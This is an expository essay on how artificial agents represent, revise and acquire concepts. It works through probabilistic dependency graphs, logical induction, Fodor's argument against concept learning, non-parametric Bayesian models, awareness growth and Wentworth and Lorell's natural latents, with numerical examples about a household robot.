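Suppose the robot's camera gives a probability of 0.9 that an object is a ball, and the gripper gives 0.8. If the robot trusts both equally, the compromise is 0.86 and the inconsistency is 0.02. If the gripper's estimate is 0.1 instead, the compromise is 0.5 and the inconsistency is 1.02, about fifty times as high. Ordinary probability can also give 0.5, but then the robot couldn't tell strong disagreement from ignorance. If the robot trusts the camera three times as much as the gripper, the compromise moves from 0.5 to 0.75.

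Bayesian updating is a special case. To record an observation, the agent adds an arrow for it and gives that arrow complete confidence. When the robot does this with the bounce from the first example, the best compromise gives the ball a probability of 0.794, as Bayes' rule did. The inconsistency is −log 0.34, or 1.08, which measures how surprising the bounce was. The agent can also delete the arrow and get its old beliefs back, whereas an agent that has conditioned on a mistaken observation has no record of its earlier beliefs. Richardson and Halpern prove that a PDG made from the tables of a Bayesian network always gives the same distribution as the network.

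For an agent that collects relations piecemeal, the main advantage of a PDG is that each relation is separate from the others. In the PDG paper's example, a network already has a table for how smoking and second-hand smoke jointly affect cancer, and a new study reports the effect of tanning beds. A Bayesian network would need a larger table covering every combination of the three factors, including ones nobody has studied, while a PDG needs only one more arrow. Two agents could likewise merge what they know by overlaying their graphs.

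But Grok is easy to exploit until she resolves the conflict. She values a ticket that pays 100 if guns are illegal at 95 according to one of her beliefs, and at 16.40 according to the others. Anyone who notices can buy the ticket from her at the low price and sell it back at the high one. The conflict is also hard to measure. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) shows that even approximating the inconsistency is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle, which is usually harder than finding one.

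Samiei and colleagues respond by resolving conflicts locally. At each step their algorithm attends to a few arrows, measures the inconsistency among them and adjusts only the tables it currently controls. They show that many familiar methods, including variational inference and GFlowNet training with their modified loss, have this form and differ in where they look and what they change. For example, the inconsistency between a classifier and a labelled picture can be reduced by changing the classifier, which is training, or the label, which is inference. Changing the picture instead produces an adversarial example, an image altered to fool the classifier. An agent could also reduce the conflict between its wishes and its expectations by believing that things will turn out well, so some beliefs should stay out of its control. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to succeed overall, because resolving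 one conflict can create another among arrows it isn't attending to. The framework also covers many methods without specifying which of them an agent should use.

### Unsure about arithmetic

A learner can know a concept perfectly and still be unsure what falls under it. For example, someone who knows the definition of a prime number may not know whether 8,633 is prime. The answer follows from the definition, so no observation of the world would help. An exact Bayesian gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so it can't represent the uncertainty of someone who hasn't finished the calculation.

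In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests forming such beliefs by working out as much structure as one can and treating the rest as random. For example, about one number in nine near 8,633 is prime, so the probability that 8,633 is prime starts at 0.11. Ruling out divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 raises it to 0.41. Ruling out other primes would raise it further, until one tries 89, which divides 8,633, and the probability drops to zero.

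Barak's main example is a network of acquaintances. Suppose you know that a large network of *n* people contains a hidden group of *k* who all know each other. The network determines whether person 17 is in the group, but finding the group could take impossibly long. You might start with a probability of *k*/*n*. If person 17 knows too few people to belong to such a group, the probability is zero. If they know somewhat more people than average, it goes up a little. If persons 17 and 27 don't know each other, the probability that both belong is zero, so the estimates respect relations between people as well as facts about each person.

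Barak wants the estimates to be calibrated, meaning that over many networks drawn from the prior, the average estimate equals the true average. Always answering *k*/*n* would satisfy this, so the estimates must also add up properly and obey rules of inference that take little computation to apply. One version, based on an algorithm called sum of squares, gives an estimate for every sufficiently simple quantity and requires that the estimate of any squared quantity is never negative. The results, known as pseudo-distributions, pass every simple test that a real distribution would pass, though there may be no real distribution that matches them. An observer with limited time will even give sensible-looking probabilities for membership of a group that doesn't exist, which Barak compares to having a view on the colour of a unicorn's eyes.

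Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, covers mathematical statements in general. It treats the agent's beliefs as market prices and requires that no trader with a fast strategy be able to make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. Prices that meet this requirement eventually settle into consistent probabilities, and they can reflect patterns among statements long before anyone proves them. The known algorithm is far too slow to run, and there is no useful limit on how wrong its prices may be on a given day.

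Both approaches replace full consistency with a weaker version that a limited opponent can't distinguish from it, though a stronger opponent could. That is about the best an agent can hope for with concepts such as *prime*, which are simple to define but have consequences that take a lot of work to derive. Barak thinks a fuller theory of such probabilities has yet to be discovered.

### Learning from comparisons

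Zhao's rules for news of the form "A is at least as likely as B" rest on three axioms. The order of two pieces of news makes no difference if they neither support nor contradict each other. News that the agent already believes changes nothing. The agent ignores outcomes that belong to both A and B when comparing them. The agent therefore moves probability only from B to A, keeps the proportions within each, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged.

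The axioms don't determine how much the probabilities should change. In the earlier example of the die, the conservative rule raised the probability of a 1 to 1/3. A "neutral" rule would raise it to 4/9, and a "radical" one to 2/3, which leaves no probability for 3, 4 and 5. Zhao shows that, among the distributions that agree with the news, the conservative rule always picks the one closest to the prior, as measured by a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

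The drawback is that learning a new statement can make the agent stop believing an earlier one, even when the two are compatible. Suppose the agent gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It hears that the second is at least as likely as the third and moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Then it hears that the first is at least as likely as the second and moves to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The second outcome is now less likely than the third, so the agent no longer believes the first statement. If it keeps hearing the two statements in turn, its probabilities approach one third each, where both statements hold, but each update slightly undoes the previous one.

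The rule can use only some of what people might tell it about concepts. It could use the remark that the thing under the sofa is at least as likely to be a ball as an orange. But most statements about relations compare conditional probabilities, which the rule can't accept. For example, "Dogs chase balls at least as readily as they chase oranges" compares the probability of a chase given a ball with the probability given an orange. The axiom about familiar news is also hard to defend as a general policy. If ten knowledgeable people tell the robot something that it barely believes, it should surely become more confident.

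### Is one formalism enough?

| Method | What the agent stores | What it offers for concepts and relations | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempered or loss-based posterior | Weights on hypotheses | Tolerates repeated evidence and stray examples | Best average forecasts under its own prior |
| Variational approximation | A distribution of a simple form | Handles many latent variables at once | Links that the form can't express |
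| Sampled hypotheses | A short weighted list | Concepts from an open-ended language | Any concept that nobody proposes |
| GFlowNet | A network that builds structures | Keeps rival causal networks in play | Knowing that it has found all the plausible ones |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Sets of distributions with scales and offsets | Concepts that leave some things open | Beliefs that don't depend on rewards |
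| PDG | Separate tables with degrees of trust | Adds or removes one relation at a time | Protection from sure losses |
| Logical induction, pseudo-distributions | Prices or estimates for statements | Doubt about what falls under a known concept | Consistency on hard questions |
| Zhao's rules | One distribution over events | Learns from comparisons | Reliable memory of earlier statements |

Most of the entries in the third column concern learning and revision. People do other things with concepts, and *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) argues that no existing formalism covers them all. The paper lists thirteen operations that recur in research on animals, people and AI, and rates ten kinds of mathematics on how directly each supports them. It gives probability its highest rating for five: adapting a concept to its context, generalising, connecting concepts to the world,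 learning and revising. Six more, among them similarity and inference, can be derived from probability with some work. The other two, combining concepts and communicating them, have to come from outside probability theory.

No formalism in the comparison gets the top rating on more than five of the thirteen. Geometry, which represents concepts as points or regions in a space, also gets it on five, including similarity and analogy. Logic gets it on four, including composition and inference, but needs other methods for learning and revision.

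Shani also used nine of the formalisms to sort the same everyday objects into categories, and compared the results with people's. The scores can't be used to rank the methods, because three methods trained on the correct categories and the others didn't. Four methods put *crowbar* among the birds because they all used the same word vectors, in which "crowbar" lies close to "crow". Methods that used lists of properties put it among the weapons. The mistakes came from the data that each method started with, so the experiment is a poor test of the mathematics.

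The ratings are Shani's judgments of how naturally a formalism supports an operation, not whether it can. Combinations of formalisms do much better than single ones. Between them, probability and logic get top marks for nine of the thirteen operations. The Bayesian models that learn logical rules already combine the two. When the robot built "ball and orange-coloured" out of two concepts it had, the grammar combined them and probability only determined how strongly to believe the result. Ellis's system works the same way, with English in place of the grammar. None of the other methods in the table provides a way to combine concepts either, so an agent that uses them can combine concepts only as far as the language of its hypotheses allows.

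## Can such an agent acquire a concept it could not already express?

Bayes' rule only moves belief among the hypotheses a learner already has, so the household robot that knew only balls and oranges could never acquire the concept *balloon*. Tempering and sampling don't help, because they also move belief within a predefined hypothesis space. Yet people seem to acquire new concepts all the time.

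### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 onwards that nobody learns a new concept. Carey (2014), following the philosopher Georges Rey, sets out his argument with three premises: all learning consists of confirming hypotheses, a learner can build hypotheses only from concepts it already has, and the concepts behind simple words such as "dog" can't be broken down into simpler ones. To learn *dog*, a child would therefore have to confirm a hypothesis that already contained *dog*.

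*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) restates Fodor's argument in Bayesian terms. Evidence can only change the probabilities of hypotheses that the learner already has. Neural networks have the same limit, since training selects weights from a range that the designer fixed. On this view, what psychologists call concept learning only changes the learner's beliefs about concepts it already had. Fodor accepted the consequence that nearly every simple word expresses an innate concept, including "carburetor" and words that nobody has coined yet. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of *fierljeppen*, a Dutch sport in which people vault canals by jumping onto a pole. Most readers will feel that they have just learned something, but on Fodor's view they already had the concept.

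Many critics replied that most concepts do have parts, but Fodor later decided that his argument didn't need the premise that they don't. In a talk recorded in Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he argued that to learn that a bachelor is an unmarried man, you have to think about being an unmarried man, and if you can think about that, you already have the concept *bachelor*. Fodor thought this seems wrong to people because they habitually equate concepts with sorting skills. In his view, being able to sort bachelors from other people is only a sign of having the concept.

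This version seems weaker to me than the original, because it makes having a concept too easy. A person who could form the thought "unmarried man" may never have done so, and may have nothing stored about it that memory or reasoning can use. In 1981 Fodor himself suggested that a complex concept might at first be available only as a hypothesis, and become available to the rest of the mind once the evidence confirmed it. By 2008 he had abandoned this idea and held that people acquire concepts through purely biological processes. Margolis and Laurence argue in *Learning Matters* (2011) that he failed to make the case for this later view.

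A concept that isn't learned need not be innate. Fodor allowed that experience might trigger a concept, much as a duckling imprints on its mother, or that a bump on the head might produce one. He denied only that a learner could arrive at the concept by reasoning from evidence.

Others reject the premise that all learning is hypothesis testing. At the same symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler argued that babies have no concepts in which to frame a hypothesis and instead redescribe what they see using about sixteen innate spatial notions, such as *contact*, *container* and *start of path*. A baby's first concept of an animal is of something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. In this account, concepts are still built out of earlier ones, but sixteen innate notions are much more plausible than a million.

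Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, finds a different gap in Fodor's argument, which assumes that anyone who forms a hypothesis must already have been able to form it. A bad darts player can hit the bullseye by luck without having the ability to hit it. Likewise, a learner that generates hypotheses at random may produce one that it could not have produced at will, and then test it. This removes the circularity, but the learner can still produce only hypotheses that its language can express.

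### Ducks, geese and gucks

Neuroscientists have had a version of the same dispute over predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and revises an internal model to reduce the errors. Some supporters of the theory have tried to explain how the brain learns the structure of that model. Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues (2022) argue in *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* that these attempts confuse structure learning with estimating numbers in a fixed space.

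They also prove a limit on agents with a fixed hypothesis space. Here, a hypothesis represents a category if it is the agent's most probable hypothesis for every member of the category. If the world has more categories than the agent has hypotheses, then either some category has no hypothesis to represent it, which they call cognitive blindness, or two categories share one, which they call category conflation. An agent that conflates ducks with geese sees only "gucks". An agent that knows only flamingos, geese and swans is blind to ostriches, and will mistake an ostrich for any of the three depending on the distance and the light.

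The proof is correct, but a fixed space can be very large, probably large enough to include a concept for every kind of bird. The paper's comparison with people, who do acquire new concepts, is more persuasive. Children learn to tell ducks from geese, and adults learned the concepts *neutrino* when it appeared in 1930 and *bitcoin* when it appeared in 2009.

Rutar and colleagues list ten small changes that would count as genuine structure learning. An agent might add a variable, as when a child learns about bacteria, or remove one, as when the child stops believing in Santa Claus. It might also split a variable in two or add a causal link. They say it is an open question when an agent should make each change.

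Bayesian scoring of causal networks adds and removes links by treating every possible network as one hypothesis in a larger space, but that space is also fixed.

### Learning to count

Perhaps a fixed space is harmless if it is as big as the space of all programs in some language. Learning then becomes a search through that space.

*Bootstrapping in a Language of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) applied this idea to counting. Children usually learn to recite "one, two, three" well before they know what the words mean. For some months a child can hand over one toy on request but gives an arbitrary handful when asked for two. The child then learns "two", later "three" and sometimes "four", and then suddenly understands how counting works for every number word in the list.

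The model starts with a few basic operations. It can check whether a set has one, two or three members, take a member away, move to the next word in the memorised list, and let a program call itself. It sees sets paired with number words, with small numbers the most frequent, and its prior favours short programs. At first the best program handles only "one". More data justify separate clauses for "two" and "three". Each clause makes the program longer, however, and eventually a different program wins:

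*If the set has one member, say "one". Otherwise take a member away, count the rest, and say the next word.*

Given three cups, the program takes away two, returns "one" for the last, and then moves forward two number words to "three". It works for as many number words as the learner can recite, including ones the learner has never heard applied to anything. The model reaches this program after passing through much the same stages as children, although nobody built those stages in.

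Fodor could reply that the program was in the space from the start. Rule and Piantadosi largely accept this but deny that it matters. If people can already represent anything a computer could compute, learning can't add to what they can express in theory, just as writing a program in Python doesn't add to what Python can express. But people have limited memory and time, so learning can add to what they can express in practice. Suppose the robot can handle rules with at most three terms. Once it has stored "round and bouncy" as *ball*, it can consider "ball, orange-coloured and edible", which was previously out of reach because it has four terms when spelled out.

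I think this is the right answer to Fodor about new combinations, but it doesn't help with new contact with the world. A robot with a camera but no thermometer can't sense heat, whatever program it runs on its images. At best it could infer heat as a hidden cause of things it can see, such as melting butter.

### A restaurant with endless tables

The Chinese restaurant process is a prior for a learner that doesn't know how many categories there are. The name comes from a picture of a restaurant with unlimited tables, where each customer is an observation and each table a category. When customer number *n* arrives, the probabilities are

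P(join a table where *m* people sit) = *m* / (*n* − 1 + α)

P(start a new table) = α / (*n* − 1 + α)

The number α sets how readily new tables open. Suppose α is 1 and, of the first three customers, two sit at one table and one sits at another. The fourth joins the pair with probability 2/4, joins the single diner with probability 1/4, and starts a new table with probability 1/4. Popular tables attract more customers, and new tables open less often as more customers arrive. With α at 1, a learner should expect about five categories after a hundred observations and about ten after ten thousand.

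The seating rule is only the prior, and the learner combines it with how well the new thing fits each table. Suppose the robot has seen two balls, which it put at one table, and an orange, which it put at another, and now it meets a balloon. None of the first three objects floated, squeaked or trailed a string. The robot estimates the chance that a member of a category has a trait as (members with the trait + 1) / (members + 2). For each of these three traits, that gives 1/4 at the balls' table, 1/3 at the orange's table and 1/2 at an empty table.

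| | Joins the balls | Joins the orange | New category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| It floats | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| It floats, squeaks and trails a string | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

The robot now has a category for balloons that nobody listed in advance. It is still an exact Bayesian, with one fixed prior over every way of dividing things into groups, and the order in which the things arrive doesn't affect the probability of a grouping. Since the number of categories has no limit, the proof about gucks and ostriches doesn't apply. The designer did supply the list of traits, though. If the robot couldn't detect floating, squeaking or string, the balloon would look like a large ball.

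Rutar and colleagues find models of this family, known as Bayesian non-parametrics, insufficient. As far as they know, such models can't discover new variables or causal connections. They also object that the models add a category only when doing so improves predictions, whereas people may also care how informative an explanation is. The first objection seems overstated, because Wood, Griffiths and Ghahramani published a non-parametric method in 2006 that infers how many hidden causes lie behind a set of observations and which observations each cause affects. The second is a fair question about human psychology, but it matters less for building a robot.

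### Discovering kinds and relations together

The restaurant process can also group things by their relations to one another. The infinite relational model, which Kemp, Tenenbaum and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses it to sort things into kinds, and gives each ordered pair of kinds its own probability that a relation holds from a member of the first to a member of the second. The model of biomedical terms used to find that chemicals cause diseases belongs to this family.

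For example, suppose the robot watches six unlabelled things, three dogs and three balls. For each of the 30 ordered pairs, it records whether the first thing chases the second. Every dog chases every ball, and there are no other chases. If all six things are of one kind, there is a single unknown chance of a chase, and the formula the robot used for bouncing and chasing gives these data a probability of 1 in 443,521,650. With two kinds there are four unknown chances, and the probability is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/7 × 1/7, or 1 in 4,900. The restaurant prior (with α at 1) favours a single kind by 30 to 1, but even after including it, two kinds are about 3,000 times as probable as one. They are also about 60 times as probable as a division that puts one particular dog in a third kind of its own.

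The robot has found the two kinds and, at the same time, the law that one chases the other, without using any information about fur or roundness. If a seventh thing turns up and a dog chases it, the robot can predict that the other dogs will chase it too. But the robot already had to be able to recognise chasing, because the model only invents kinds to explain a relation it is given.

### Spare slots

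A simpler approach is to give the agent more categories than it needs and leave some of them blank. Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020) tried this in a simulation in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*. Active inference is a theory that the brain perceives and acts so as to minimise free energy, the negative of the bound used in variational inference.

Smith and colleagues' agent saw eight animals, four birds and four fish, that differed in size, colour and whether they had wings or gills. It had eight slots for concepts. A blank slot predicted every feature about equally, so it explained an unfamiliar animal better than any concept the agent had already learned, though it explained a familiar animal worse than the right concept did. When the agent assigned an animal to a blank slot, the slot's predictions shifted towards that animal's features. They call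 this model expansion.

An agent that lacked only the concept *sturgeon* and already had the other seven identified every animal correctly after about 50 exposures, with no feedback on its guesses. When it knew seven animals and saw only those, it left the eighth slot unused for 80 trials, then filled it when a hawk appeared. Learning several missing concepts was harder. An agent that lacked all four birds did well in six runs out of eight, but in the other two it merged two of the birds, for example by learning only that there are large birds. Starting with no concepts, the agent averaged 81% after 2,000 exposures. If it already knew the difference between birds and fish, it reached 93% to 98% in seven runs out of eight, so broad concepts seem to make narrow ones easier to learn.

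The agent also needs to clear slots it has filled unnecessarily. It can do this with Bayesian model reduction, in which it fits the full model and then calculates, without refitting, how much better or worse a version with fewer concepts would have explained the same data. Smith and colleagues showed the agent between two and seven animals, with 100 runs for each number, and checked how many concepts this procedure kept.

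| Animals shown | Runs that kept the right number | Most common number kept |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | 7 |
| 6 | 69 | 6 |
| 5 | 80 | 5 |
| 4 | 45 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |

The last row is less bad than it looks, because the agent had several copies of "bird" and several of "fish" and so still distinguished only birds from fish. When the researchers gave the agent the correct features of each animal beforehand, reduction found the right number every time. The problem was therefore what the agent had learned about the animals, which reduction couldn't fix. Smith and colleagues suggested merging slots whose predictions are nearly the same, but left that to later work. AXIOM, a more recent game-playing agent, both adds and merges components.

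Rutar and colleagues, who had chiefly this work in mind, describe the move from blank slot to concept as mere relabelling, because the total number of slots never changes. Smith and colleagues concede that the total is fixed, and call the expansion only "effective". The simulation also can't show what happens when slots run out, because three features with two values each allow only eight kinds of animal, and the agent has eight slots. But "relabelling" understates what the agent does, because filling a blank slot lets it draw inferences that the blank slot didn't support.

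### When the list itself grows

The remaining possibility is to let the agent add a hypothesis that its prior didn't cover and give it a rule for adjusting its other beliefs. Economists and philosophers call this awareness growth. Suppose the robot gives 0.3 to *ball* and 0.7 to *orange*, and its owner tells it about balloons. The robot now has to assign a probability to *balloon*, but it can't get that probability by conditioning, because the news doesn't rule out *ball* or *orange*.

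Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the ratios between old beliefs should stay the same. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent had already considered, and P⁺ is its belief after the list has grown, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

If the robot gives 0.2 to *balloon*, it should scale the others down to 0.24 and 0.56, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 7. Like ordinary conditioning, the rule is conservative, since the agent leaves unchanged whatever the experience didn't bear on. The rule doesn't determine how much probability *balloon* should get.

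The problem is that learning of a new possibility can change the probabilities of old ones. Before hearing of balloons, the robot assigned a probability of 0.38 to the dog chasing the thing on the table and 0.62 to the dog ignoring it. If dogs always chase balloons, these become 0.504 and 0.496. The ratio of balls to oranges is unchanged, but a chase has gone from unlikely to slightly more likely than not. To keep the ratio of chasing to ignoring fixed as well, the robot would have to believe that dogs chase exactly 38% of balloons.

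Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives a more everyday counterexample. You see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. You hadn't thought of that, and an affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship. The ratio of those two probabilities has changed, though you have done nothing irrational.

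A defender of the rule could split this into two steps, with awareness growing first and beliefs shifting afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing prompts the second step. They conclude that the old ratios should stay fixed only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison.

Even that may be hard to turn into a formal rule. *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) compares two cases that start with the same probabilities. In the first, you are staying in a flat with Bob, a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a 0.5 probability of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. You should presumably still think Bob and the landlord equally likely, so your probability that the singer is a tenant goes up. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you give 0.5 to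 heads and 0.5 to the lion that you think is always on the tails side. Then you find out that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. Here heads should stay at 0.5, and the probability of *lion* should fall. The old beliefs and their logical relations are the same in both cases, yet the right responses differ.

Mahtani infers that people already have some attitude towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, discovering a second tenant in a flat would astonish you if you had known the flat for years, but not if you had arrived last night. On this account, becoming aware of a possibility often reveals a belief you already held. Mahtani doesn't extend the account to radically new concepts or to children's learning, the cases that worried Fodor.

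One could avoid the problem by giving the robot a hypothesis called "something else" from the beginning, but Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a proposition whose content it can't specify. There is also a practical difficulty, because Bayes' rule requires a probability for the evidence if "something else" were true. The empty restaurant table and the blank slot both stipulate this probability by treating an unknown kind of thing as equally likely to have any of the known features.

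### Agents that draft new laws

*Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that keeps adding to a short list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a law that predicts how some features of the world will change after an action. For example, a law might predict that if the agent walks from its office to the kitchen, it will be at the coffee machine. A random process generates new laws, and the agent discards any law that experience contradicts.

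The chance that a law gets suggested is the product of two factors: how probable it is given everything the agent has observed, and how likely anyone is to think of it. For the second factor they use

P(law is considered) = 2^(−K)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out the law, given the laws already suggested. A law that takes ten more bits to state is about a thousand times less likely to come up. A small variation on an existing law is cheap, so ideas tend to arrive in families. No computer can calculate K in general, and Sunehag and Hutter present the formula as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

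The agent acts on whichever combination of surviving laws predicts the most reward. If the prediction is wrong, acting on it usually exposes the error and rules out a law. The number of such contradictions can't exceed the number of laws introduced, which limits the agent's mistakes once the true laws have been introduced. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that this optimism is dangerous in a world where one mistake can be fatal.

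Sunehag and Hutter's scheme gives the agent a reason to take a new law seriously, which reverse Bayesianism does not. The agent favours laws that are simple and fit what it has already seen, so old evidence counts for a new law even though nobody had the law in mind when the evidence came in. This requires the agent to keep a record of its past. The agent is also given the features used in the laws from the start. They admit that this is unrealistic, and note that when a law fails, the agent might do better to revise the concepts in it than to throw it out, but they don't say how it should choose.

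### Created or uncovered?

| Approach | What the agent can gain | What it needs from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Search among programs | Any combination of its basic operations | The basic operations |
| Chinese restaurant process | Any number of kinds | The features that distinguish them |
| Infinite relational model | Kinds, and laws that connect them | The relations |
| Spare slots | Kinds, up to a set number | The features and the slots |
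| Reverse Bayesianism | A place for any new possibility | Somebody to supply the possibility |
| Evolving hypothesis classes | Laws | The features and a language for laws |

By Fodor's standard, programs, restaurant tables, spare slots, relational kinds and newly drafted laws merely uncover concepts latent in the agent's design. Only reverse Bayesianism deals with possibilities from outside the original space, and it doesn't explain where they come from.

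That standard seems too strict for most purposes. If a concept is a reusable part of the agent's model that sorts cases and supports inferences, then the robot acquired a concept of balloons when it opened a new table for them. The counting program is new in the same sense, and so are the kinds that explain who chases what. Even a filled slot qualifies, although the designer set the maximum number of slots. Rule and Piantadosi go further and reject the idea that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. They use information theory to measure the degree to which a mind has a concept.

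Fodor's argument still holds for features and relations that no combination of the agent's existing ones can express. A robot whose owner fits it with a thermometer gains such a feature without learning it.

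## Would two agents that observe the same world form the same concepts?

Two robots with identical cameras could watch the same kitchen for years and predict what happens there equally well, yet form different concepts. If they share the concepts *dog* and *ball*, one can tell the other that dogs chase balls, and the other can use that fact. If they don't, they may have to exchange raw recordings. Similarly, a person may struggle to find out what a robot believes about balls if the robot doesn't share the person's concept of a ball.

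### Three explanations of one dog

Two models can make all the same testable predictions and be quite different inside, a difficulty popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The robot's records of bouncing and chasing couldn't show the direction of an arrow between the two, and they don't determine its latent variables either. Half of the objects bounced, and the dog chased 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Suppose three agents each posit a hidden trait that half of all objects have and that affects bouncing and chasing separately.

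| Hidden trait | Chance of a bounce, with / without it | Chance of a chase, with / without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Lively" | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.875 / 0.125 |
| "Bouncy" | 1 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| "Tempting" | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1 / 0 |

All three agents predict the recorded figures exactly. With "lively", for example, the chance that an object both bounces and is chased is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.4. "Bouncy" is only another name for bouncing, and "tempting" for being chased. More records of the same kind won't lead the agents to the same concepts, because each agent's predictions are already correct.

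A new kind of observation might distinguish the two agents' concepts. Suppose the trait also affects whether a thing squeaks. The agent with "bouncy" expects that once it knows whether a thing bounces, knowing whether it gets chased will tell it nothing more about squeaking, while the agent with "tempting" expects the reverse. At most one of them is right. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves a much more general result of this sort. If the data come from sufficiently diverse classes, a learner can identify the hidden concepts behind them without assuming what type of concepts they are or how they produce the data. If the data are less diverse, the guarantee still covers some of the concepts. The result is encouraging, but it assumes that a definite set of hidden concepts produced the data, which is easier to justify for a simulation than for a real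 setting such as a kitchen.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts an agent can rely on others to have. Two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice can't see Bob's latent variables and knows only that they account for every connection between X₁ and X₂. She wants to be certain that anyone who knew the values of Bob's latent variables could work out the value of hers.

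Suppose the parts are two photographs of the same thing on the kitchen table, taken on different evenings. Each shows whether the thing is a ball or an orange, and whether the lamp was on that evening. All of these are fair coin flips, so each photograph holds one bit that it shares with the other and one bit of its own. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: given the latent, the parts are independent of each other;
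- redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out the latent.

The kind of thing on the table meets both conditions. Once you know that it is a ball, one photograph tells you nothing about the other (mediation), and either photograph shows that it is a ball (redundancy). A latent that recorded both the kind and the first evening's lamp would meet only mediation, because the second photograph doesn't show that lamp. A constant latent would meet only redundancy.

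The central theorem connects the two conditions:

if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′

This is because either photograph is enough to determine Λ′, which makes Λ′ something the photographs have in common. Λ accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain Λ′. Therefore, if Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob could be using determines it. If Bob's is natural too, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names.

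Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition guarantees that Alice's latent follows from Bob's. Bob could use the first photograph itself as his latent, since it trivially accounts for its connection with the second, or he could use the second. For Alice's latent to follow from his in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either photograph alone, which is the redundancy condition. The agents with "bouncy" and "tempting" made these two choices. Nothing that varies can be worked out both from a bounce alone and from a chase alone, so no exact natural latent exists in that example, which is why the agents could form different concepts.

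Exact natural latents are rare. They exist only where some quantity has the same value in every part and the parts are otherwise independent. The theorem is more useful because it tolerates error. Let ε₁ measure how far the parts are from being independent given Λ, and let ε₂ be the doubt about Λ′ that remains after seeing one part, both in bits. Then with two parts,

doubt about Λ′ given Λ ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

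In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing the second batch leaves her with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. Therefore, any latent variable that makes the batches independent once its value is known, such as the coin's bias, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

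Grouping throws into batches helps the robot too. Suppose a ball bounces nine times in ten, an orange bounces one time in ten, and the robot is equally likely to be throwing either. Its uncertainty about which object it has is 0.47 bits after one throw and 0.04 bits after five. Whether the object is a ball or an orange is therefore an approximately natural latent between two batches of five throws, and any agent that can explain why the batches resemble each other can recover it to within 0.09 bits.

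The standard physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any moderately sized region gives nearly the same temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once you know the temperature, the details of one region are almost no help in predicting those of a distant one. However an alien physicist explained the connection between distant regions, they would have a variable from which we could compute the temperature. The same reasoning applies to the biased die. The agent without the concept of bias can still estimate the bias well from the first 500 rolls, so the concept translates even if that agent never uses it.

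Wentworth and Lorell suggest why different minds might arrive at natural latents without trying to agree. No latent that explains the connection between the parts can contain less information than a natural latent, so a system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel would tend to send the natural latent and little else. They expect this of well-adapted systems but haven't proved it.

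### What Alice and Bob must already share

Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into parts. Suppose the lamp lights the wall behind the table as well as the thing on it. Bob cuts up the photographs and puts the two pictures of the table in one pile and the two pictures of the wall in another. Both piles show the state of the lamp on each evening, but only the table pile shows the kind of thing on the table. Dividing the same photographs differently has changed the natural latent from the kind of thing to the state of the lamp. The theorem therefore derives agreement about concepts from agreement about parts, and choosing the parts may already be a step in forming concepts.

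The agents must also make exactly the same predictions about those parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, shows that nearly the same isn't enough. A cable takes in a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the cable works and copies its input to its output, so the agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message. The other is almost sure that the cable is broken and outputs unrelated noise, so its natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but their latents differ by a million bits.

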